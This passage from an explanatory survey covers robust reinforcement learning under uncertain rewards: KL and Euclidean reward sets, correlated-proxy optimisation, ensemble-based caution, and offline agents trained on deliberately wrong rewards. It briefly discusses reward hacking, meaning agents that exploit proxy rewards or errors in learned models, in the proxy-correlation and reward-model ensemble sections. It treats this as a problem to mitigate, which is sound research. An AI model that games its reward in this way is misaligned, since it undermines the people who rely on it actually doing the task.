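In tasks with several steps, the constraint applies separately in each state. The penalty depends on how the agent's behaviour in a state differs from the reference's, and it has no term for how familiar the state is. A delivery robot that slips off its usual path incurs no penalty there as long as it acts as the reference would. Brekelmans and colleagues also analyse a penalty on the visitation distribution, where the worst-case cut to the reward is (1/β) log(d(s, a)/d₀(s, a)), with d and d₀ the visitation distributions of the agent and the reference. This version penalises the agent for visiting a state more often than the reference did. In either version, the adversary can cut the reward without limit for any action the reference never takes, so the agent never takes that action either, whatever β is.

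### Uncertainty that is the same everywhere

Suppose each of an agent's rewards could be up to α lower than estimated. If every episode has ten steps, the worst case subtracts 10α from the return of every policy. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so the agent does what it would have done without any uncertainty. The same is true of discounted tasks that never end, since the discount weights on the steps add up to the same total for every policy.

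If the agent can end an episode early, equal uncertainty at every step favours short episodes. Suppose one route takes ten steps and returns 6, while another reaches an exit in two steps and returns 2. Their worst-case returns are 6 − 10α and 2 − 2α, so the agent leaves early once α is above 0.5. Above 0.6, each step of the longer route has a negative worst case. Like a learner that earns −1 at every step, the agent then has a reason to end the episode quickly, even in an unfamiliar way.

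So the agent retreats to familiar states only if its uncertainty about them grows more slowly than its uncertainty about other states. We can't compare these growth rates using only an average level of uncertainty, such as the size of the set.

### A round set spreads the visits out

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, study an agent that knows how the world responds to its actions and has an estimate of every reward. The set contains every reward function within a Euclidean distance α of the estimate. They prove that a policy's worst-case return is its estimated return minus

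α √(Σ d(s, a)²),

where d is the visitation distribution. The square root is large if the agent concentrates its visits on a few state-action pairs and small if it spreads them evenly. Under the worst reward in the set, the reward falls most for the pairs that the agent visits most.

This formula doesn't involve the data. For the two actions in the earlier example, the agent always takes the rare action if α is at most 1. It takes that action 69% of the time at α = 2 and 54% at α = 10, approaching an even split rather than the reference's mix of 90% and 10%. If the common action had been the better one, widening the set would have shifted the agent toward the rare action.

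Gadot and colleagues note that their results also hold for weighted distances, so we can weight the round set by the data. Suppose changing a pair's reward uses up the adversary's budget in proportion to the pair's share of the data, w(s, a). The penalty then becomes α √(Σ d(s, a)²/w(s, a)), which is smallest when the agent's visits match the data exactly. Widening the set therefore pushes the agent back toward the data under these weights, whereas under equal weights it pushes the agent to spread out its visits.

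The penalty depends on the distance used to define the set. Gadot and colleagues show that if the set limits the largest change to any single reward, the penalty is the same for every pair, as in the case of equal uncertainty above. If it limits the sum of all the changes, the adversary applies the entire allowed change to the most-visited pairs. If each pair has its own range, the penalty is the average width of the ranges along the agent's path, as with the count-based penalties in offline learning.

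The next table shows what the agent does in the two-action example when each set becomes extremely wide. The count-based row assumes 90 records of the common action and 10 of the rare one, with ranges of c/√n.

| Set of rewards | Probability of the rare action as the set widens |
|---|---|
| KL set, reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | Approaches 0.1 |
| KL set, uniform reference | Approaches 0.5 |
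| Euclidean ball | Approaches 0.5 |
| Same range for both actions | Stays at 1 |
| Separate ranges, narrower with more data | Drops from 1 to 0 when c passes about 4.7 |

Gadot and colleagues compared a policy trained on a single ball of possible rewards over the whole reward function with one trained on a separate ball of the same radius for each state. They tested both on 1,000 rewards sampled from a distribution in which errors in different states were correlated. The single-ball policy had a better average in its worst 5% of cases and depended less on the choice of radius. Separate balls let every state have its worst reward at once, which adds the same kind of extra caution as taking the worst case at each step.

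They also trained agents on two simulated control tasks, a car that must get out of a valley and a four-legged walker. Both tasks included a penalised region, and the researchers changed its extent at test time. When the change was large, agents trained with the visit-spreading penalty did better than ordinary ones. This robustness is useful when nobody knows where the bad region will be. However, these agents could practise in the environment, whereas an offline learner that spread out its visits would soon reach states its data doesn't cover.

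### A uniform reference pulls toward randomness

Many reinforcement learning methods reward the agent for keeping its actions random, which has the same effect on the policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference. Suppose that, with this reference, the common action earns 1 and the rare action earns 0. The agent takes the rare action less than 1% of the time at β = 5, 27% at β = 1 and 48% at β = 0.1. The rare action is worse and less familiar, yet the agent takes it more often as β falls and the set of possible rewards widens.

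Brekelmans and colleagues describe a grid world where the agent gets 5 points for reaching a reward pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the cell next to the pill, the adversary cuts the reward for moving toward the pill and raises it for moving toward the water. The agent barely deviates from the best route when the penalty is weak. A strong penalty makes it robust to much larger changes in the reward but lowers its guaranteed return.

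A policy alone doesn't determine which rewards it guards against, because the set also depends on whether we use a randomness bonus or the equivalent KL penalty. The two differ by a constant, so they produce the same policy. But under the randomness bonus, the worst-case cut to the reward is (1/β) log π(a), which is never positive. The imagined adversary then only raises rewards, and the set doesn't contain the original reward. Brekelmans and colleagues say that earlier plots based on this version wrongly suggested that more regularisation could make an agent less robust.

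### Rewards that resemble the proxy

Neither the KL set nor the ball uses any information about how good the proxy reward is. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. Their agent plans for the worst reward that has this correlation with the proxy and a fixed average and spread under the reference policy.

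If we rescale rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, every reward in this set is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses the uncorrelated part. The agent therefore maximises

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

where P is the policy's average proxy reward. The χ² here is the chi-squared divergence between the policy's visits and the reference's, Σ (d − d₀)²/d₀. The P² appears because the adversary can't do anything about the part of the departure that lines up with the proxy.

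Suppose a robot's reference policy takes dirt roads on 90% of its trips and gravel and mud on 5% each. The proxy reward is 1 for gravel, 0 for dirt and −1 for mud. If r is above about 0.73, the robot always takes gravel. Below that, it takes dirt 90% of the time and gravel 10%, and it never takes mud. It doesn't go back to the reference policy even if r is tiny, because moving trips from mud to gravel changes the visits exactly in proportion to the proxy, which increases the return under every reward that correlates positively with the proxy. The robot is confined here too, but it keeps the one change that is an improvement under every reward in the set.

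Strictly speaking, lowering r replaces the set of possible rewards rather than widening it. A reward has only one correlation with the proxy, so the sets for r = 0.9 and r = 0.4 have no members in common, and the rewards in the second set resemble the proxy less.

As with the KL set, the adversary can assign arbitrarily bad rewards to pairs that the reference never visits. In practice, the agent has to estimate how unusual each pair is, and Liu and colleagues found that errors in this estimate let agents stray from the reference. They studied an earlier method, ORPO, that penalises the same divergence but relies on a single proxy. Its agents still visited regions that the reference never or rarely reached, because the network that compared the agent's visits with the reference's had not been trained enough. Training that network for longer substantially reduced visits to pairs the reference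 had never reached.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering grid world and language model training. Their policies had better worst-case returns and were competitive on the true reward. The comparison favours them somewhat, because their method optimises the worst-case score and they also used that score to choose r. They chose values from 0.3 to 0.9 and acknowledge that there is no principled way to pick one when the true reward is unknown.

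The researchers also worried that a broad set of rewards would make the agent too cautious, so they tried a version limited to weighted sums of known features. This version had the best worst-case performance on rewards of that kind. When they added features that had been missing in training, its performance fell, while the general version lost very little. The narrower set had left out rewards that mattered, as with the colour values in Lavaland.

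### What happens when researchers turn up the penalty

Researchers often train the same offline learner with several penalty coefficients. Most of these experiments penalize uncertainty about a learned model or differences from recorded actions, so they test the general pattern and not the KL equivalence. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that penalties on model uncertainty also correspond to a soft form of worst-case planning over models that specify both rewards and transitions.

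Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a policy for a four-legged robot on recordings of an expert that followed velocity commands. From the reward, they subtracted λ times the disagreement among five networks that predicted the robot's movements. They tracked the reward and this disagreement, which roughly measures distance from the data.

| Penalty coefficient λ | Behaviour in the learned model | Behaviour when tested |
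|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High reward, because the policy exploits errors in the model | Collisions, unstable walking or no walking at all |
| 1.0 | Reward rises steadily and disagreement stays under control | Best performance |
| 2.0 or more | Policy stays where disagreement is low | Robot often stands still or makes small, ineffective movements |

The penalty in this experiment was for uncertainty about movement, and the reward function was known. Increasing the penalty kept the policy in familiar states, but the return rose and then fell. Large penalties didn't return the robot to the expert's behaviour of following the commands. An uncertainty penalty favours the behaviour whose outcome the networks agree on most, and standing still is presumably easier to predict than walking. A penalty for departing from the expert's policy would instead have pushed the robot towards following the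 commands.

Penalties that pull toward recorded actions can also be too strong. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the strength of such a penalty on two datasets from a simulated two-legged cheetah, one from a partly trained policy and one from an expert. Stronger penalties brought the learned actions closer to the dataset, but performance consistently fell at the two highest settings, 2.0 and 2.5, even with the expert data, where staying close should do the least harm. Closeness to good actions evidently doesn't guarantee a good policy, perhaps because the penalty also distorts the value estimates from which the policy learns.

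The best coefficient also depends on which policy the agent falls back on. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) combines a frozen policy with a second policy suited to a new goal, and varies the weight on the frozen one. The best weight was 0.7 or more in 12 of 18 test settings. It was 0.3 or less in five, but in three of those every weight gave very poor results. In the other two, the second policy was better than the frozen one for the new goal, so putting less weight on the frozen policy worked better.

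A penalty can also fail to confine the agent. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) tested an offline learner that chooses actions from camera images and is penalized when its models disagree. The learned policy still failed often and reached situations that its models predicted badly. Without the penalty, the agent learned no meaningful behaviour. A separate filter, also trained on offline data, was more effective at keeping the system safe.

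## Do agents that learn their own reward uncertainty become cautious in new situations?

In the invented lava example, the worst-case planner took the detour because somebody had included −10 among lava's possible weights. An agent could instead train many neural networks on the same rewards and treat each one as a reward hypothesis. The networks should agree about situations like those in training, but may disagree about new ones. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this disagreement can make an agent cautious. The agent became cautious in all of the paper's tasks, but only if it had enough data to learn which options were safe.

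Their agents learn in a familiar environment where they observe rewards, then act in a new one where they observe no rewards and learn nothing more. Nobody tells them which actions are safe. The researchers define caution as aversion to risks that come from lack of knowledge rather than chance. They have in mind what people do in unfamiliar settings, such as asking for oversight, choosing the more certain of two similarly promising options, or staying where mistakes do less harm.

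### Two thousand networks and the k worst of N

The researchers train 2,000 networks to predict rewards. Each starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different order. The agent then improves its policy over 100 rounds using the k-of-N rule. In each round, it does the following:

1. It draws N of the networks.
2. It calculates the current policy's value under each and keeps the k networks that give the lowest values.
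3. It averages the rewards that these k networks predict, and works out how much better each action would have done than the current policy.
4. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, and in the next round chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

The largest N is 20. In the first version of the paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explain that the number 2,000 comes from 100 rounds of 20 networks.

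If k equals N, the agent plans for the average reward. If k is 1 and N is large, it plans for nearly the worst case. For values of k in between, the rule approximates the CVaR of the worst k/N of the hypotheses. The shortcut in the fork-in-the-road example returned 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. On average, the shortcut scores 7 under 10-of-10, 4 under 5-of-10 and about −16 under 1-of-20, while the known route always scores 6.

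A 1-of-20 planner takes probabilities into account, unlike a strict worst-case planner. It takes the shortcut if the probability of harm is below about 0.7%, because the 20 networks then rarely include the harmful hypothesis.

### Asking for help with a picture of a boot

In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and has eleven actions. Ten correspond to the digits and give a reward of 1 if they match the image and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always gives 0.25. The researchers call it asking for help, but to the agent it is just another numbered action. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees images of clothing or letters.

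An agent that relies on a single network asks for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. It can choose any of ten digit actions instead of asking for help, and the network only has to overrate one of them for the agent to do so. The table shows how often the most cautious agent, 1-of-20, asks for help.

| Images | Worst network chosen for each image | Worst network chosen once for all images |
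|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |
| Familiar digits | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The figures for familiar digits come from a table in the 2021 version, while the main text of the 2025 version gives them as below 2%. Either way, caution does little harm on familiar images. All the policies labelled between 96.9% and 99.4% of the test digits correctly.

The agent chooses the help action because the networks all predict the same reward for it. According to the 2021 version, this can happen if training favours small weights. A network's last layer multiplies the features of an image by a set of weights and adds a number that is the same for every image. For the help action, the weights shrink toward zero and the added number settles at 0.25, so every network predicts a reward of 0.25 whatever the image. The predictions for the digit actions still depend on the image, and networks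 that started from different weights predict different rewards for those actions when shown a boot.

This explanation is plausible, but it depends on ordinary training favoring small weights, because the digit networks had no explicit penalty on large ones.

To see the effect of disagreement, suppose that for one boot, 30% of the networks predict a reward of 0.9 for the action "8", and the others predict 0. The average is 0.27, so a planner that averages picks "8" over asking for help, which gives 0.25. A 1-of-20 planner will almost certainly have a network that predicts 0 among its 20, so it asks for help.

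The same numbers show why the agent is less cautious when it chooses the worst network once for all the images. Suppose there are 10,000 boots, and each network gives high predictions for a different random 30% of them. Always picking the tempting digit then has an average value close to 0.27 under every network. The worst of 20 networks would typically give about 0.262, still above 0.25, so the agent would never ask for help. The real agent still asked for help on 29% of the clothing images, presumably because a network that overrates one boot tends to overrate similar ones.

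How often the agent asks for help also depends on the reward for help, which the designer sets and the agent learns. When the researchers lowered this reward to 0.1, cautious agents asked less often. When they raised it to 0.5, the agents asked about almost every unfamiliar image, and the 1-of-20 agent also asked about 7.6% of the familiar digits.

### Caution without a designated safe action

A simpler program could do well in the first task by detecting unfamiliar images and always asking for help with them. The next task rules this out by removing the help action. Action *a*, numbered 0 to 9, gives a reward of *a* + 1 if it matches the digit and −(*a* + 2)/9 if it doesn't. Choosing 0 wins 1 or loses 0.22, while choosing 9 wins 10 or loses 1.22. If all ten digits are equally likely, every action has an expected reward of −0.1, so the actions differ only in how much they can win or lose.

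Low-numbered actions are therefore the cautious ones. If a network predicts a 20% chance that the action matches an unfamiliar image, action 9 looks worth about 1.02 and action 0 only 0.02. A planner that trusts such predictions will prefer high numbers. No action in this task has a certain reward, so a pessimistic planner has a reason to choose low numbers, which risk the least. On clothing images, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents did choose lower-numbered actions on average than the agents that weren't pessimistic. On letters, when the agent chose the worst network once for all images, the differences were smaller, but more pessimistic agents still chose lower numbers.

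A third task brings back the help action but makes its value depend on a signal that accompanies each image. When the signal is on, asking for help gives a reward of 0.05, which is better than any wrong label but worse than a correct one. When it is off, the reward is −1.22, as bad as the worst possible mistake. With the signal on, pessimistic agents asked for help with clothing and letters much more often than other agents did. With it off, they never asked and chose low-numbered actions instead. They had learned when help was worth asking for. Predicting the same value for help every time would not have been enough, because the networks had to learn that its value depends on the signal and not on the image.

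### An agent that knew too little to be cautious

An agent with less training might be more cautious, since it knows less. The researchers tested this by repeating the first task with 1%, 10% and 100% of the digit images. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards, so that the agent couldn't learn the reward for help from a single example.

With 1% of the data, making the agent more pessimistic didn't make it ask for help more often. The researchers conclude that the networks hadn't seen enough data to infer that asking for help gives a small but consistent reward. With 10% of the data, more pessimistic agents did ask for help more often, and the relationship was even stronger than with the full dataset.

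One percent of the data is 600 images, so if the agent had known that the reward for help was constant, it could typically have estimated that reward to within 0.004 by averaging the 600 noisy rewards. But the agent also had to learn that the reward didn't depend on the image. Networks that make many passes over a small dataset can memorise the noise attached to each image, and the researchers made 10,000 passes over this one. The networks may therefore have disagreed about the reward for help on a new image, just as they disagreed about the digits. The paper doesn't test this explanation separately.

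If they did, this is the same as the earlier case of equal uncertainty, where pessimism doesn't change the agent's choice. The results at 10% also fit this explanation. Perhaps 10% of the data was enough to learn the value of help, while the networks still disagreed more about unfamiliar images than they did after training on the full dataset.

### Obstacles on the road

The last task involves planning several steps ahead. A car drives on a grid with two lanes and a shoulder on each side. It can change lanes, accelerate, brake or cruise, at speeds from 0 to 3. It sees two cells ahead, so at top speed it travels farther in one step than it can see. It earns 1 for each cell it moves forward, loses 2 for each off-road cell, and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. Obstacles appear only on the shoulders during training, but they also appear on the road in the new environment.

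Agents that weren't pessimistic almost always drove at full speed, as they had in the familiar environment. More pessimistic agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and were moving more slowly when they did hit one. The training data didn't determine the reward for a collision on the road, but some networks predicted that the penalty for off-road collisions applied there too. The pessimistic agents took these networks' predictions into account when planning, so they slowed down.

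So a pessimistic agent doesn't necessarily repeat what it did in training. The usual behaviour in the driving task was to go fast, but the cautious agents stopped doing so. The best policy for familiar digits almost never asks for help, yet the cautious agent asks about most boots when it plans for each one separately. In both cases the agent moved toward options with less at stake or a better-known reward, rather than actions it had taken often. A strong penalty for departing from the policy learned in training would have kept the car at full speed.

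The new situation was also less strange to the agent than lava was to Alice's robot. The agent had already encountered obstacles and learned that hitting them off the road was bad, so it only had to account for the possibility that the same was true on the road. The input also encoded pavement, ditches, the car and obstacles separately. As in the versions of Lavaland with ready-made features, the networks didn't have to learn to tell an obstacle from the road under it.

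### When the networks agree and are all wrong

An ensemble can make an agent cautious in a new situation only if its members disagree there, and they may not disagree if they all make the same mistake. Suppose each of 20 networks has an independent 10% chance of missing a hazard. The chance that all 20 miss it is negligible. But if there is also a 5% chance that something in the shared training data makes every network miss it, the agent will miss the hazard at least 5% of the time, however many networks it has. Lowering *k* doesn't help in those cases, because none of the networks predicts the harm.

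Earlier research on language models found shared errors of this kind. Reward models, which score a language model's outputs, usually start from a network pretrained on large amounts of text. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models that scored summaries. One model picked the summary it scored highest, and other models then scored that summary. Models that started from the same pretrained network as the first also overestimated the summary's quality, while models that started from a different one scored it significantly lower. Ensembles whose members differed only in their later training were therefore not diverse enough. The paper concludes that reward-model ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The 2,000 digit networks avoid this source of agreement because each started from its own random weights, but repeating a large model's pretraining for every ensemble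 member would be very expensive.

The networks can also agree because a new input resembles familiar ones. When 1-of-20 didn't ask for help with a letter, it was usually a letter like *o*, *s* or *z* that resembles a digit. (An appendix to the 2025 version describes the opposite pattern, but the main text and the 2021 version both describe this one.) Treating an *o* as a 0 may be harmless. But if the *o* required a different response, the networks would agree on the wrong one and the agent would have no warning.

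A network can also learn to ignore differences that didn't matter in training. If every network in an ensemble had done this with Lavaland's raw observations, none of them would have distinguished lava from ordinary ground.

When the agent sees a boot, all the networks predict that asking for help is worth 0.25, but this agreement is untested because they were trained on the reward for asking only with digits. If nobody answered requests about clothing, all the networks would be wrong in the same way, and even the most pessimistic agent would keep asking. The task with the availability signal doesn't cover this case, because the agent had learned in training what the signal meant.

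### Known physics and small worlds

The agents in these experiments are uncertain only about rewards. Mohammedalamen and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. Snow changes how a car handles as well as how the road looks, but the driving agent knows exactly how its car will respond, so the experiments don't cover icy roads. The researchers consider uncertainty about movement much harder to handle, because a sound planner might have to base its actions on everything that has happened so far.

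The planner also stores a separate decision for every state and calculates the policy's exact value under each network it samples. This is feasible for a small grid but not for most real tasks. Training the driving networks took about 833 hours of processor time, while each 100-round planning run took about three minutes.

The researchers prove that the k-of-N rule eventually approaches the best policy in tasks that never end, but the guarantee needs far more than 100 rounds. After *T* rounds, the best policy found can fall short by at most

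2U√A / ((1 − γ)√T), plus a term for sampling error,

where U is the largest possible size of a reward, A is the number of actions, and returns are scaled to lie between −U and U. With five actions, γ = 0.99 and 100 rounds, the first term is about 45U, although no two policies can differ by more than 2U. It doesn't fall to 2U until about 50,000 rounds, which would require a million networks at 20 per round. In practice, the researchers report that the policies' values levelled off quickly.

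They also deliberately define no reward for the new environments and judge caution by the agents' behaviour, so the results can't show whether caution was worthwhile. Suppose hitting an obstacle on the road carries the same penalty as hitting one off it. A collision at full speed then reduces the reward by 6, while slowing from 3 to 2 reduces it by 1 on every step. Even if slowing down prevented every collision, it would increase the total reward only if the faster car hit an obstacle more than once every six steps. If the obstacles were pedestrians, the penalty from training would be far too small, and slowing down would be worthwhile even if collisions were much rarer.

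## When does staying with the familiar protect against a wrong reward?

The driving experiment couldn't show whether caution helped, because nobody had defined a true reward for the new roads. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports a more direct test. The researchers replaced the rewards in standard offline datasets with deliberately wrong ones, trained agents on the altered data and scored the agents by the true reward. Some did as well as agents trained on the true reward, while others failed badly. The outcome depended largely on how people had collected the data.

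### A hopper that learns from the wrong reward

In one task, a simulated one-legged hopper earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. An episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the hopper falls. The researchers tried three wrong rewards at each step: zero, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Under the reversed reward, hopping forward loses points, so an ordinary learner would do best by falling over at once.

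In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues' adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC) learned from data collected by a partly trained policy. The data averaged 44.3 on the D4RL scale, and an agent that copied the recorded actions scored 53.3. ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 when every reward was set to zero, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with reversed rewards. With each of the wrong rewards, it stayed up for an average of more than 997 steps, compared with 457 in the data.

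The wrong rewards look better than the true one partly because the datasets differed. For the wrong rewards, the researchers had deleted the transitions in which the hopper falls. When they deleted these for the true reward too, its score rose to 88.1. The deletion mattered more with data from a policy that acted at random, where the true reward scored 5.6 with the falls and 18.8 without them, while the wrong rewards scored between 18.4 and 30.5.

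### A constraint that nobody wrote down

Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, a task lasts 20 steps, and moves have no random outcomes. The returns of two policies can then differ by at most 40. If a learner subtracts 41 for any step outside the data support, nothing it could gain out there will make up for leaving. It therefore solves this problem:

maximise the return under the given reward, subject to never leaving the data support.

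The researchers call this tendency to stay inside the data a survival instinct. None of the learners they tested is explicitly constrained to stay there, so they have to prove that pessimism produces the tendency. They consider all the reward functions that match the given reward on the data but can be as low as −R elsewhere. Under every one of these functions, a sufficiently pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. One of the functions is the given reward minus a large penalty for leaving the data, so the learner must rarely leave. The researchers prove this for ATAC, ARMOR and MOReL, among others, and sketch a proof for a version of MOPO that also learns its reward. The proofs assume a finite number of states and ignore the difficulty of finding a policy that stays inside the data.

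Unlike imitation, the constraint provides a safeguard by covering everything that happens later as well as the next action, as in the example of the corridor that most robots turned back from.

Whether the constraint helps depends on which policies satisfy it. If they all did well by the true reward, it wouldn't matter what the given reward was. The paper's definition of positive data bias is slightly weaker than this condition, because the given reward also rules out some policies. A dataset has this bias, for some class of possible rewards, if maximising any reward in the class under the constraint leads to a true return within ε of the best possible. The degree of bias is 1/ε, which is infinite when ε is zero.

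With a sufficiently pessimistic learner and data that cover an optimal policy, the shortfall is then at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows and the learner becomes more pessimistic. The same learner also does well if the reward is correct but the data have no helpful bias. The researchers call this double robustness, meaning that the learner needs either a good reward or data with a helpful bias.

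Data from an optimal policy have an infinite positive bias, because a learner can stay within the data only by following that policy. But the data's support includes every action that occurs, however rarely. Suppose an expert takes a terrible action once in every thousand visits to a state. An imitator will rarely take it, while a pessimistic learner with enough data may take it every time if the given reward favours it. More varied data therefore raise the best return a learner can reach with the true reward, but also give a learner with a wrong reward more bad policies to choose from.

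### The key and the lava

A five-by-five grid containing a key, lava and walls illustrates the theory. The agent can turn or move forward, and the task lasts 20 steps. Reaching the key gives a reward of 1, and staying there afterwards carries no penalty. Touching lava carries a penalty of 1, and every other action a penalty of 0.01. The dataset contains 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it touches lava and the recording stops.

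An imitator that takes the most common action in each state walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, gets the best possible return, 0.92, whether it is given the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

In this version, the algorithm gives any state missing from the data at a given step a value below the lowest possible return. When a recording stops at the lava, the data contain no next action, so the lava keeps this low value. An episode that reaches the key continues to the final step, after which the remaining value is 0. Reversing the reward makes the lava worth 1 and the key −1, but this change is too small to offset the low value where the recording stops.

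The protection came from stopping the recording when the agent touched the lava, not from any information in the algorithm about lava. If the researchers had kept recording, both routes would have lasted 20 steps, and the algorithm would have chosen the lava with either the reversed reward or all zeros. With zeros, it would have done so because the lava route appears four times as often in the data and would therefore have a smaller count-based penalty.

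In this dataset, longer episodes come from better behaviour, which the researchers call a length bias. This bias can arise whenever failure ends an episode or a supervisor steps in before an accident. The hopper data have it because a fall ends the episode. The researchers deleted the falls because the bias would disappear if the learner treated a fall as a permanent end state, since the hopper could then stay inside the data by lying on the ground.

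### Where the wrong rewards did harm

The researchers trained about 16,000 agents, including roughly 6,600 to tune settings. They used five learners: ATAC, a related pessimistic method called PSPI, conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning (which has no explicit penalty) and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a target return. The test tasks were hopper, walker2d (a two-legged walker) and halfcheetah, the simulated cheetah described earlier. The table gives ATAC's average scores over 10 training runs. "Varied" data come from many policies of differing quality, and "mixed" data come from a partly trained policy and an expert.

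| Data | Data average | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, varied | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, partly trained | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, varied | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, partly trained | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
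| Halfcheetah, mixed | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, however badly the cheetah runs, so there is no length bias. On the partly trained data, agents trained on wrong rewards did about as well as imitation. On the mixed data they did much worse than imitation, because an agent can stay within the data just as well by running badly as by running well. On the expert data a wrong reward did little harm, because the data contained no poor runs.

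The varied hopper and walker2d data have some length bias, but they include many ways of staying upright, some of them slow. On these datasets, wrong rewards lowered ATAC's scores by 18 to 53 points. The agents still scored at least 1.8 times as high as imitation, so the bias partly protected them. An agent can also stay upright without doing the task. With reversed rewards and data from a random policy, the hopper stayed up for 959 steps on average but scored only 30.5.

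Conservative Q-learning did far worse on walker2d. On the partly trained data, it scored 81.4 with the true reward, but 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with zero, random and reversed rewards. On the mixed data, its score fell from 109.3 to 0.8, 0.1 and 28.0 with those same three rewards. Its scores were similar across all four rewards only on the expert data, at about 108.

However, the wrong rewards may not have caused these failures. Even with the true reward, conservative Q-learning scored only 2.1 on the partly trained data and −0.2 on the mixed data without the recorded falls. The researchers suggest that its training becomes less stable without recorded endings. A conservative method may therefore fail to keep the walker upright, even when the data include long episodes in which it stays up.

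The decision transformer was mostly insensitive to the reward, scoring between 62.4 and 63.5 on hopper data from a partly trained agent, whichever reward labels it was trained on. It has no pessimism, but a wrong reward has less influence on it because it doesn't explicitly maximise returns.

For every learner except the decision transformer, the researchers also tried up to four settings that affect pessimism on each dataset and reward. They kept the setting with the best true score, then reported results from new training runs. This helped the learners, but a designer who has only a wrong reward couldn't choose the setting this way. The best setting also depended on the reward. ATAC is more pessimistic when its coefficient β is small, and the chosen β was 1 or less on 14 of the 15 D4RL datasets with the reversed reward, but on only 8 with the true one.

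### Marking success instead of failure

In robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, success can create a length bias. For each of 15 tasks, the researchers recorded 10 attempts by a program written for the task and 100 by a noisy version of it. They marked success as a permanent end state, while failed attempts stopped after 500 steps, so reaching the goal was the only way to stay within the recorded data indefinitely.

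In peg insertion, ATAC succeeded in 82% of tests with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards, 83% with random rewards and 92% with reversed rewards, compared with 58% for imitation. The random and reversed rewards were never negative, so a long failed attempt earned more than a quick success, and the learner had to be pessimistic enough to ignore this incentive. But in picking an object from a bin, ATAC succeeded in only 41% of tests even with the true reward, compared with 72% for imitation.

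The researchers added the success markers themselves. In the original benchmark, every recording lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, and they note that such data generally have no positive bias. A designer who can recognise success well enough to mark it already has some information about the true reward, even if the reward labels are wrong.

These biases complicate comparisons between offline learners, because a high score may owe little to the reward. The researchers therefore propose training on all three wrong rewards and estimating a dataset's bias as

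best possible return / (best possible return − lowest of the three true returns).

If we take 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's results give a value of about 12 for the partly trained hopper data and 1.7 for the mixed halfcheetah data. The value is 1 for a dataset on which some wrong reward leads to a score of 0.

This check is relevant to later work that replaces rewards. *SR-Reward* (2025) replaces the recorded rewards in offline datasets, including D4RL, with learned ones to test whether they can substitute for the true reward. It uses different learners from the survival instinct study, so ATAC's scores don't apply to them. Running those learners with zero rewards would show how much of their success comes from the data. The method also keeps the version of the policy with the highest measured return from each training run, and measuring that return again requires the true reward.

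### Deleting the dangerous steps

The theory also implies that an agent will rarely enter unsafe states if the data contain only safe ones and some policy can stay within them. The researchers tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots do tasks such as "button", "push" and "circle". They deleted every transition that the benchmark marks as unsafe, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the true reward.

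The benchmark counts an agent as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. That corresponds to a total cost of about 34, so a "safe" agent can still do some unsafe things. ATAC stayed within the limit on 9 of the 16 datasets and PSPI on 6. The best specialised safety method for each dataset, which learned from all the data and knew the cost limit, stayed within it on 7.

On the four circle datasets, ATAC's costs ranged from 2.79 to 5.96, and the specialised methods' from 0.69 to 2.53. The researchers suspect that a safe policy is hard to learn from these data, since other methods struggled too. That can't be the whole explanation, because ATAC's cost was more than twice as high on all four. Perhaps no policy could reliably stay among the transitions that were left, but the paper doesn't test this. The researchers call the results preliminary, and each rests on only three training runs.

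Learning from safe data alone would be useful where collecting examples of what to avoid is unethical, such as in medicine when it would require harming patients.

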